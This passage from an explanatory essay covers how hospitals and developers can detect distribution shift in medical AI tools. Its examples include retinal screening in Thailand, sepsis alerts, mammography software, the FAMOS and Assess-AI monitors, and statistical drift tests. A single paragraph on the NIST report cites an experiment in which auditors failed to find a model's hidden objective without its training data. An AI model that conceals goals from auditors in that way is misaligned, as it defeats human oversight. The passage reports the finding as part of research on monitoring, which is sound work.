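Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists, and nurses who photographed patients' eyes could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading. Google had developed a model that could in principle give an answer within ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the model.

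Google had trained the model on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject any that fell below a certain standard. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*'s *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the photograph showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

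The quality standard that the developer had built into its product worked as a crude shift detector. It could not determine whether a dark photograph would lead to a wrong answer, but it rejected photographs that might have caused unnoticed errors. The nurses saw each rejection on their screens immediately, and they knew the rooms where they had taken the photographs. They could retake or edit a rejected image, but they could not change the standard.

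Google's researchers learned how the poor lighting affected the clinics by visiting them over eight months. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team responded by changing the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed a referral had to travel. The clinics could not have made this change alone, because it needed Google's agreement and the specialists' time.

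*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the model's accuracy that ran alongside the fieldwork. Among 7,651 patients at nine sites, the model detected 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease, while the specialists who checked every image as a precaution detected 84.8%. The two were almost equally good at identifying patients without it. The model was therefore accurate on the patients in the trial, but the trial excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), says the slow connections and camera problems still have no validated solutions.

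### Errors that cause no extra work

In Michigan and Thailand, nurses noticed a problem because it made more work for them. A missed case makes no extra work at first, because the patient goes home or a doctor makes the diagnosis without the software, and nobody has a reason to ask why there was no alert. This is a serious objection to relying on operators, because missed cases are often the most dangerous errors a medical model makes.

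The Scottish upgrade could easily have lowered Mia's scores instead. A service using the tool would then have seen fewer recalls and perhaps welcomed them. The missed cancers would have come to light only over the following months and years, as individual women were diagnosed.

A model can also miss many cases without anyone noticing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reviewed 145,885 visits to two US county emergency departments in 2023. The first version of Epic's model produced no alert in 3,180 of the 5,433 visits by patients with sepsis, or almost 59%. Staff could not have learned this rate from the alerts they received. The review does not show that performance had fallen, since the model may never have worked well there.

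Drift over many years is just as hard to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its own period. A nurse might eventually complain about the false alarms but would be unlikely to notice one more missed case in 100 patients.

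Defenders of the operator can reply that a hospital can have an expert check a random sample of the cases the model cleared, rather than wait for staff to notice a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an English evaluation of 20,258 eye-screening episodes that did this. People examined every case in which the software found disease and a random 10% of those in which it found none.

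Such a sample doesn't have to be large to expose a problem as big as the one in the county emergency departments. About 2.3% of the visits without an alert involved sepsis, so a random 500 of them would contain about eleven missed cases on average. Measuring a small change in the miss rate would take many more visits, and an expert has to spend time labeling each one.

Some British hospitals have gone beyond sampling. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent trial of Mia in a Birmingham screening service, alongside the two people who normally read each set of images. The researchers reviewed the cases on which the software and the readers disagreed. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study*, a trade news report, radiologists at another English unit, in Derby and Burton, found that an AI tool recalled more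 women than their human readers and missed significantly more cancers. These were one-off evaluations, not checks for drift, but a hospital could repeat the procedure after every upgrade. This would be cheap only where people still do all the reading, because a hospital that had replaced one of its readers with the software would have to pay someone to do the extra work.

The expert should also not know the model's answer. Finlayson and colleagues note that radiologists came to rely so heavily on an earlier generation of mammography software that they missed more disease. An expert who knows that the model has cleared an image may be inclined to clear it too.

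Even a careful second reading cannot find every missed case. In the Scottish programme, 156 women developed breast cancer between screening rounds after the human readers had cleared them. The clinical team reviewed the earlier mammograms of 86 of these women and found no visible sign of cancer in 68 cases. An expert auditing those images at the time would have agreed they were normal. To count such errors, a hospital has to link its screening records to later diagnoses, and the next screening round may be three years away.

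## The case for shared or independent monitoring

A hospital that links its screening records to later diagnoses can count the cancers its model missed, but it may not know why the model missed them. In Scotland, the health service had the mammograms, the diagnoses and the machines' software versions, while the developer, Kheiron, could recalculate Mia's thresholds. The argument for shared monitoring is that in many shifts, as in this one, neither party has enough information to detect the shift, explain it and repair the model alone. Each must then share some of what it has with the other, or both must share it with someone independent.

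### What each party would hand over

The company with fifty hospital customers could help them monitor its pneumonia classifier by sending each hospital a summary of its reference sample. The summary would give the average and spread of various image features and the share of patients of each age and sex whom the classifier flagged in testing. The company could also list known failure modes, such as poor accuracy on images from portable machines, and notify hospitals before every update so they would know whether a jump in flagged cases had followed one.

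Some developers already disclose part of this through an American College of Radiology (ACR) programme, in which participating manufacturers publish training details, limitations and the scanner models they used in testing (Wald, 2023). A hospital with a different scanner can then see before buying that its images may not resemble the test images. AMIA (2025) asked for similar openness about updates, including what changed during retraining and how performance shifted.

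In return, the hospital would send telemetry, such as the number of X-rays processed, the share flagged, and the make and software version of the machine that took each image. It would also send outcomes, meaning radiologists' final reports or later diagnoses, matched to the classifier's answers. Ideally, it would send its plans too, such as a scanner replacement next May.

Privacy law mainly restricts what the hospital can send the company. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and that a supplier's privacy commitments to business customers may also forbid sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, because timestamps and other details can still identify a person. Aggregate figures are safer but less informative. If a hospital reports only the monthly share of patients flagged, the company can't tell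 when an increase came entirely from one machine.

Trade secrecy mostly limits what the developer would share. A detailed description of the training data helps competitors, and a list of failure modes gives customers reasons to buy something else. Developers also worry that describing their data will expose them to legal claims. Rao and colleagues list both this worry and trade secrets as reasons developers stay silent.

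Fear of liability affects both parties. In March 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, held a workshop on monitoring AI devices after sale. Participants suggested that manufacturers hesitate to report incidents because a report might look like an admission of wrongdoing (*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, MHRA, 2025). The agency had received few reports about AI devices, and participants could not tell whether this was because the devices worked well, people didn't know what to report, or monitoring was missing problems.

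Liability can also encourage monitoring. A lawyer at the workshop thought manufacturers could be liable for harm involving their products, which might make them monitor more actively. But this incentive is weak when nobody traces an error to the model, as with many missed diagnoses. A hospital may also worry about liability, since a record of falling accuracy shows what it knew and when. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) argue in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that good records instead protect a hospital by showing that it took reasonable care.

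### NIST's open question

The NIST report on monitoring is the most systematic account of these obstacles. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues published the results, sorted into gaps, barriers and open questions.

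One of the gaps is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants asked when a company should report a problem to its supplier and when to its customers. Some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A paper in the review points out that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how people use it unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. Participants also complained that much of the information is proprietary and that there is little incentive to report incidents. Rao and colleagues cite the hidden-objective experiment, in which the team without the training data failed, as an example of information asymmetry.

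Under the heading "Who Monitors?", the report leaves open who should do the work. Participants also asked who should fix a problem once someone finds it, how to spare users the burden of checking, and how to make outside testing continuous when it is often a one-off event. The report records opinions from meeting notes and concentrates on generative AI. It is good evidence that practitioners have not agreed on how to divide the work, but it doesn't compare ways of dividing it.

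### FAMOS, a monitor that leaves X-rays in the hospital

Federated monitoring is one way around the privacy obstacle. Each hospital analyses its data on its own computers and shares only totals and trends. The London company Newton's Tree has built such a system for medical AI, the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS). According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, a manufacturer can follow its own product at every site, a hospital can follow every product it uses and look up individual cases, and a regulator can follow combined trends across products and sites.

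*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, describes a system with three monitors, which track the images given to AI tools, the tools' outputs and how often human readers agree with the tools. The team tested it on old chest X-rays, 898 from Leeds Teaching Hospitals and 564 from NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. Two commercial tools, from Qure.ai and Annalise, processed the images inside each organisation's network, and the results reached the FAMOS dashboard after an average of 20 seconds. FAMOS needed neither the developers' training data nor access to their models' internals.

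**Images.** A general-purpose X-ray model from Microsoft, RAD-DINO, first turned each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes it. The researchers reduced each list to 27 scores that together captured 88% of the variation between images. They then calculated Hotelling's T², which measures how far an image lies from the average image:

T² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the image's list of scores, m is the average list, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. Dividing by S gives a deviation less weight if images commonly deviate in that way. The 27 scores were standardised and uncorrelated, so T² was in effect the sum of their squares and averaged about 27.

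FAMOS flagged images with a T² above 53.3. At Leeds, it flagged 78 of 898 images, and Luis and colleagues attribute 90% of these flags to real problems with image quality. Of the 66 images they categorise, 43 showed poor positioning, 16 showed implants or medical devices and 12 had artefacts, with some images in more than one group. Staff can often correct poor positioning by retaking the X-ray, but a pacemaker would still appear in the new image.

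The number of flagged images is not evidence of a shift. To set the threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the same 898 images, found the value that the top tenth of each resample exceeded, and chose a value near the upper end of those 1,000 results. Slightly fewer than a tenth of the images would therefore exceed it, whatever they looked like. Because m and S also came from these images, a new scanner that changed all of them equally would have moved the average too and might have gone unnoticed.

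To detect a shift, a hospital would need to fix m and S using data from an earlier period, or get them from the developer. For 27 scores, m and S consist of 27 averages and 378 variances and covariances. A developer could send these 405 numbers, with instructions for calculating the scores, without sending any patient's record. The hospital could then check on the first day whether its images resembled the training data. FAMOS did not try this.

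**Outputs.** For each finding that a tool could report, such as an enlarged heart, the researchers used an initial set of cases to estimate how likely the tool was to report it in a patient of a given age and sex. They then plotted a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small pieces of evidence that this likelihood has changed. If p is the expected probability of a positive output and the chart is designed to detect a multiplication of the odds by R, the standard amounts to add are:

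after a positive output: log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]

after a negative output: log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)]

FAMOS used R = 2 to look for too many positives and R = ½ to look for too few. Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of patients. With R = 2, each positive adds about 0.60 to the total and each negative subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to fall while the tool flags 10% and to rise once the tool flags more than about 14%. In the standard version the total cannot drop below zero, so months of normal results don't delay the alarm for a later change. The adjustment for age and sex prevents alarms caused only by the hospital admitting more elderly patients, who have more findings.

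At Leeds, most findings stayed stable. One tool reported more cases of diffuse upper airspace opacity than expected and fewer of aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta, while the other reported more mediastinal masses. These four alarms could be due to chance, because the researchers set each chart's limit by simulation to raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, and each finding needed two charts. Two tools with 20 findings each, for example, would need 80 charts and raise four false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and say that some of their signals may be due to chance. Even a true alarm would show that the outputs had changed but wouldn't explain why.

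Four readers at each site judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. They could accept a tool's output, which meant agreeing with every finding, or reject it. At Leeds, agreement began at about 72% and did not change significantly. In Glasgow, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the fitted model (p = 0.02). This might be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it. The MHRA's earlier report on the pilot called it a pattern of over-reliance. Luis and colleagues are more careful, because nobody had established the correct answers and the readers might have been learning, rightly, to trust the tools. Only one of the four Glasgow readers showed a clear upward trend, and no individual's chart crossed its limits.

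The Glasgow readers were trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical work, including night shifts, while those at Leeds were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. A developer that received only images and outputs would not have known this. These differences matter for detecting shift because hospitals often use a radiologist's report as the label for a case. If radiologists increasingly copy the model, the labels will match its outputs even when they are wrong.

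The study shows that two NHS organisations can run such a system, but not that the system would detect a harmful shift. The researchers replayed old images without introducing a known shift to test whether FAMOS would detect it, and they did not measure the tools' accuracy. The first and last authors are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which is independent of the AI developers but has a product to sell. The last author, Haris Shuaib, founded the company.

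FAMOS also kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted Glasgow's too late. The results for images and outputs therefore cover only Leeds. The MHRA's interim report had described four clusters among the Glasgow images, probably because the images came from four hospitals. Differences like this between sites could affect a model, but the final study could not investigate them.

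### A registry that compares hospitals

In a registry, many hospitals submit records in the same format to one body, which pools them and reports back. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that professional societies have set up registries of AI devices partly because regulators' databases lack the information users need. The most relevant here is Assess-AI, run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), because it collects results from live use. The ACR announced it in November 2024 in *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*.

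A participating hospital installs the ACR's software on its own network. The software sends the registry each AI result, the text of the radiologist's report with identifying details removed, some patient demographics, and information about the scan, such as the equipment and software version. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain. The registry treats the answer as a "surrogate ground truth" and compares the AI result with it.

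Labeling cases with a language model is cheap enough to do on a scale that no panel of experts could match. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used one to evaluate a brain-bleed detector on 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. Pooling data also gives a registry more cases than any single hospital has, which makes small changes easier to detect.

The registry updates its comparison with national figures every month, which helps a hospital tell a local change from a widespread one. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, give the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers agreement. A hospital that filtered the results by scanner and software version could find the connection that the Scottish researchers found only years later. Staff can then identify the disputed cases on the hospital's own network and examine the images, reports and AI results together.

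The registry cannot do this for every model. ACR (2026) lists twelve uses that Assess-AI currently supports, including bleeding in the brain, collapsed lungs and breast density. Pneumonia is not among them, so the company with fifty customers could not yet rely on the registry. The images stay at the hospitals, so the registry records a new scanner's name and software version but not how the pictures have changed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), a hospital cannot view another organisation's results. It can compare itself with facilities of a similar type and region, but two hospitals with the same faulty upgrade would not know they shared the problem unless the ACR told them.

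The surrogate labels also have weaknesses. The ACR acknowledges that language models can misread reports. If the radiologist and the tool both miss a bleed, the registry counts the case as agreement. The same happens if the radiologist defers to the tool, so growing automation bias could look like better performance.

A single agreement rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 4% of head scans show a bleed, the radiologists report every one, and a tool that used to find them all starts missing half. Agreement between the tool and the radiologists falls by only two percentage points, because the other 96% of scans are unaffected. A hospital should therefore track agreement separately for the scans on which the radiologist reported a bleed.

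### When each party assumes the other is watching

Critics of shared monitoring worry that when two parties are both responsible, each will leave the work to the other. Suppose a developer and a hospital would each detect 60% of harmful shifts working alone. If both worked just as hard when sharing responsibility, and their successes were independent, they would detect 84% between them. If each relaxed and detected only 30%, they would detect 51% between them, less than the 60% either would detect with sole responsibility.

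There is some evidence that this happens. At the MHRA's 2025 workshop, manufacturers and hospitals each complained that the other did not engage enough, and participants described manufacturers' current monitoring as limited and mostly a reaction to incidents. At a separate event, organisers divided experts into vendors and hospitals and gave them a hypothetical AI failure. According to Newton's Tree's *The Next Frontier of Medical AI* (2025), the groups "turned on each other" because nobody had clear duties, and in some real cases nobody monitors the product after sale. Newton's Tree profits if hospitals believe this, but the complaints at the MHRA workshop are consistent with it. The lost Glasgow data are a small example from Newton's Tree's own project, where nobody copied the data within the required 30 days.

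Supporters usually reply that shared monitoring fails when the duties are vague, and that the remedy is to specify who does each task and which results require them to act. Coombs and colleagues recommend that a hospital keep an inventory of its AI tools with a responsible owner for each, write down the duties of doctors, administrators and vendors, and require vendors to announce significant changes. The practice standard the ACR approved in 2026 also calls for hospitals to define stop rules, which state in advance when to stop using a tool. Participants at the MHRA's workshop were interested in a standard for contracts under which manufacturers would engage hospitals to evaluate products on site.

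Those participants also proposed two thresholds, a lower one that would trigger closer monitoring and a higher one that would trigger intervention. For the pneumonia classifier, a hospital and the company might agree that if the share of flagged patients rises by a quarter, a named radiologist will review 100 cases within a week and send the results to a named engineer. If the share doubles, the hospital will suspend the tool that day and the company will start looking for the cause. With these duties assigned, neither could reasonably assume that the other was handling the problem.

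Thresholds are difficult to set. One suggestion at the workshop was that a 5% deviation from a benchmark should trigger an investigation by the manufacturer, but a sensible figure depends on the measure, the product and the hospital. Participants therefore favoured local thresholds, and wanted them low enough to leave time to prevent harm. But a threshold that is too low produces more alarms than staff can investigate, and some participants feared that updating a model frequently in response to alarms could make its drift worse. The MHRA's report on the pilot lists the lack of clear methods for setting thresholds as an unsolved problem. When the agency held another workshop in February 2026, there were still no defined minimum requirements for monitoring changes to AI devices, according to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

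These agreements are still necessary when the monitor is independent. The ACR can tell a hospital that its agreement rate has fallen, but it cannot suspend the tool or retrain the model. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The question is also open for FAMOS, because Luis and colleagues did not study what anyone did after an alarm.

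## How shift is detected, and whether it takes training data or large samples

Most methods for detecting shift without labels are two-sample tests. The person running the test compares live cases with a reference sample and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, the test signals a shift.

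Developers and operators can both run these tests, because the calculations are fairly simple and free software exists for them. But the two usually have different reference samples and see different numbers of live cases.

### Four tests and the access they need

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per case. Suppose a hospital records the average brightness of every chest X-ray. For each brightness v, it works out the share of reference images at or below v, written F_ref(v), and the same share of live images, F_live(v). The test uses the largest gap between the two:

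D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_live(v)|

If 50% of reference images and 62% of live images have a brightness of 100 or less, and this is the largest gap at any brightness, D is 12 percentage points. With 500 images in each sample, chance produces a gap above about 8.6 points only 5% of the time, so the test signals a shift. With 50 images in each sample, the threshold is about 27 points, so the hospital would miss the same change. Dolin and colleagues recommend the related Anderson–Darling test when rare events matter, because it is better at finding differences at the extremes of a distribution.

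Testing 32 image features separately will probably raise at least one false alarm by chance, as with the many charts in FAMOS. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a single feature needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, to count as a detection.

Checking inputs one at a time can work in practice. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit, an Israeli health service, monitors the inputs of a model that predicts hospital admissions from 48 features. After March 2023, a new test kit gradually changed the recorded values of LDH, an enzyme measured in blood, and Clalit's monitor detected the change. LDH apparently had little influence on the predictions, so a monitor that compared only the model's outputs might have missed it.

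Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features together. Suppose bright X-rays used to have high contrast and now have low contrast, while the overall spread of brightness and the overall spread of contrast are the same as before. Separate tests of brightness and contrast would find nothing, but MMD could detect the new combination. It relies on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is

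k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where a and b are the two cases' lists of features and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cases score 1 and very different ones score almost 0. If a and a′ are random reference cases, b and b′ are random live cases, and E is the average over such pairs, then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

When both samples come from the same distribution, a reference case resembles a live case as much as it resembles another reference case, so the terms cancel. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester shuffles all the cases, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this perhaps a thousand times.

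Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that with a suitable kernel, including this one, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. They also warn that no test of this kind can be guaranteed to perform well at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions. The calculation becomes slow as samples grow, since 1,000 cases in each sample already make about two million pairs, but the paper offers a faster version that uses fewer pairs.

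Another approach is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from live ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test in which the tester labels every reference case 0 and every live case 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy will be close to 50%. When accuracy is measured on 200 cases, a result above about 56% signals a shift.

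The tester has to divide the cases between training the classifier and measuring its accuracy, and both require many cases. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test on 200 cases detects the shift only about 41% of the time, while a test on 1,000 detects it about 94% of the time. Using more cases for the test leaves fewer for training, so the classifier may not learn the difference.

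The classifier can also help find the cause, because the tester can look at the cases it most confidently marks as new. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution, and detected a shift. Many of the images that the classifier most confidently marked as new were sixes, and the sixes in the training set slanted slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a real difference but one of no practical importance.

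Black box shift detection leaves out the images and compares only the model's outputs. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. If π is the share of patients who have pneumonia, then

share flagged = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

When 1% of patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags 5.85% of patients, and when 5% have it, the classifier flags 9.25%. A hospital that sees the flagged share rise to 9.25% can calculate that the disease rate is now 5%, provided that the images of sick and healthy patients look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues prove that under this condition, called label shift, the model's outputs change if and only if the proportion of cases in each class changes. The model need not be accurate, but it has to respond differently to each class. If it flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate, the hospital could not infer from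 its outputs how many were sick.

None of the four tests needs labels to detect a change, but inferring the disease rate also requires the model's error rates. The table shows what else the tester needs.

| Test | Needed from live cases | Needed from the reference sample | Can a summary replace the reference cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One number per case | The same number per case | Yes, a detailed histogram |
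| Maximum mean discrepancy | A list of features per case | The same features per case | Partly, with an approximate version |
| Old-versus-new classifier | Images or features | Images or features, in the same place | No |
| Black box shift detection | The model's outputs | The model's outputs on reference cases | Yes, the distribution of outputs |

The approximate version of MMD converts each case into a few hundred numbers and compares the two samples' averages. A developer could calculate its average and a threshold from its own data in advance, then send both to a hospital. Training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones is the least convenient test for two separate organisations, because one has to give its cases to the other.

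Access to the model's internals matters only for some choices of feature. Many testers use values from a layer near the end of the network, which a hospital cannot read from most finished products. The hospital could instead take features from a general-purpose image model, as Luis and colleagues did for FAMOS.

### How many cases are enough

Rabanser and colleagues compared the tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They simulated shifts in ways such as adding noise, rotating or enlarging the images, and removing part of one class, then gave each test between 10 and 10,000 live images. The table shows the share of these shifts that four of the methods detected.

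| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Test of the model's final answers only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

Comparing the model's scores worked best overall, even for shifts that break the assumption behind Lipton and colleagues' proof. This helps operators, because a hospital can record scores without the developer's help if the product displays them. A product that displays only "flagged" or "not flagged" omits much of this information. In this experiment, the final answers for 1,000 images were about as useful as the scores for 100. A hospital that intends to monitor a tool should therefore ask for the scores before buying it.

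The average detection rates combine very different results for different shifts. With 100 images, comparing the scores detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small ones. Removing some images of one class, a form of label shift, was particularly hard to detect, with a success rate of 7% at 100 images and 40% at 1,000. Hospital images differ from digits in many ways, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a test will perform in a hospital, but they show that the sample size needed depends strongly on the shift.

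Kore and colleagues tried similar methods in 2024 on a collection of 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken at Trillium Health Partners between January 2016 and December 2020. One monitor used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. Another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three compared samples with MMD.

For COVID-19, the researchers compared 500 images from a period of about 30 days with 500 from an earlier period, separated by a 30-day gap. The combined monitor detected the first wave late, while AUC stayed level. It did not need the classifier's training data, because the reference sample was the hospital system's own earlier images. The sample size may have contributed to the delay, because visits fell early in the pandemic and the researchers extended any period with fewer than 500 images until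 it had enough.

Detecting a change in the mix of patients took many more images. The researchers simulated a growing proportion of men by filling part of the new sample with male patients only. With 500 images, the combined monitor never detected the change, even when the male-only part was half the sample. With 4,000 images, it detected the change only once that part reached 40%. If half of the usual patients were men, that would be a rise from 50% to 70% men. A hospital taking 50 X-rays a day needs 80 days to collect 4,000, and one taking five a day needs more than two years.

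Detection also depended on which group of patients grew. With 4,000 images, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. Kore and colleagues first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect, since patients under 35 made up only 6% of the total. But the monitor was also better at detecting an increase in inpatients, who were the majority, than in outpatients. They found no explanation, and warned that such a monitor might protect some groups of patients less well than others.

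Newer work shows that the choice of features can matter as much as the sample size. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and resolution. They ran the original and altered images through two public classifiers and compared samples of 200 images. A monitor using the classifier's internal values raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and one using the classifier's outputs did so in 52%.

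They also changed the internal values directly, in directions that do not affect the output of the classifier's final layer. The internal monitor detected all six of these changes and the output monitor detected none. Missing them matters only if the shift is harmful, but the experiment shows that an operator who records only outputs cannot detect some changes.

The earlier studies, in which outputs did well, differed from this one in the methods they compared or the changes they simulated, so the results may not conflict. Rabanser and colleagues compared outputs with raw or compressed images but did not test values from inside the classifier. Kore and colleagues, who found outputs nearly as sensitive as outputs and images combined, mostly simulated changes in the patients, whereas Badea and colleagues changed only the images' appearance. It seems likely that outputs are good at revealing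 a change in who the patients are, while a new scanner is easier to detect from the images or the model's internals.

Monitoring tools can detect some shifts from very few cases. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then ran two free monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on groups of 16, 32 and 64 photographs. Detection generally improved with larger groups, but one of the tests in Alibi-Detect had a consistently high detection rate with only 16 photographs.

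Sixteen photographs were enough to detect the shift because everything about the new collection was different, including the places and the cameras. A small sample would probably also be enough if a hospital sent a model the wrong kind of scan. Almansour and Tonguz measured how long the tools took to calculate a result, but not how long it took to collect the photographs. For a hospital, collecting the scans accounts for nearly all of the delay.

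### The reference sample decides what a test can find

A two-sample test can detect only differences from its reference sample. Suppose a hospital installs the pneumonia classifier in March and uses that month's X-rays as the reference. If the hospital replaces a scanner in June, the test can detect the change. But if the hospital has always used portable machines, on which the classifier performs badly, the reference sample already contains many portable X-rays, and the test won't detect the problem in later months.

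A Scottish hospital that had started using Mia at its original threshold would have had the same problem, because a monitor that used the first month as its reference would have treated the very high recall rate as normal. People would certainly have noticed such an extreme rate, but they might not notice a tool that flags 13% of scans when it should flag 10%.

To detect a mismatch that exists from the first day, the hospital needs the developer's data or a summary of them. For a KS test, the summary can be a histogram of each feature or of the model's scores. The hospital can then run the model on a few hundred of its own recent scans before using it on patients. If it has labels for those scans, it can also compare the model's accuracy on them with the developer's published figure, which is another kind of summary.

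The training data are not always a good reference. The networks that Zech and colleagues tested could nearly always identify which hospital an X-ray came from, so a sensitive test will find a difference between almost any new hospital's data and the training data. An alarm on the first day is normal, and the hospital learns more from the size of the difference than from the alarm. A developer could make the comparison easier by sending separate summaries for several hospitals where the model is known to work. The new hospital could then see whether it differs from them more than they differ from one another.

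Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared several reference samples in a simulation. Their model uses breast MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour before surgery. They used four collections of scans to represent four hospitals, added artificial drift to the model's outputs, and monitored those outputs in small batches with KS tests.

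When each hospital used evaluation data from all four as its reference, it detected 90% of the batches with drift but also raised false alarms on 35% of the batches without it. That many false alarms would be expected if some hospitals had always differed from the average. When each hospital used only its own share of the evaluation data, it detected 86% and raised false alarms on 14%. That was the best result overall, but a new customer usually can't do this because it has contributed nothing to the developer's evaluation data.

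A hospital without such data could use its first live batch as the reference. In the simulation, this detected 66% of the batches with drift and raised false alarms on 20% of the others, probably because the first batches were so small. An adaptive reference detected 82%, with false alarms on 21%. It starts with the developer's data and gradually gives more weight to the hospital's own, but only while the test finds no drift. This seems a sensible compromise, though a change too slow for any of the tests to detect could gradually become part of the reference.

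The results varied widely between runs, and two of the four hospitals had only 11 and 14 reference cases. The simulation also began with data the researchers assumed had no drift, so it did not test whether using any of the references would have detected a mismatch present from the start.

The age of the reference sample also affects which changes a hospital detects. If it always compares this month with the month before last, it will notice sudden changes but may miss slow ones. A flagged share that rises by a quarter of a point each month will rise three points in a year, but each comparison will show a rise of only half a point. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but one from August will trigger an alarm every winter, when pneumonia becomes more common. A hospital with enough records can compare each month with both references and with the same month of the previous year.

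### Estimating gaps before release

A developer can look for weak spots before there are any live cases to test. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure of how much of a model's future work will consist of cases it has hardly seen. The developer first sorts its data into kinds of case, or states. For chest X-rays, a state might be a combination of machine type, patient's position, age group and disease. If P(s) is the probability that a future case belongs to state s, and N(s) is the number of examples of that state in a sample of n cases, then the blind-spot mass is

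B(τ) = sum of P(s) over all states with N(s) < τ

where τ is the smallest number of examples that the developer considers sufficient.

The individual probabilities of states missing from a sample are unknown, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates their total as the number of states that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size. If a developer sorts 10,000 X-rays into states and finds 300 states with a single example each, about 3% of future cases should belong to states missing from the sample.

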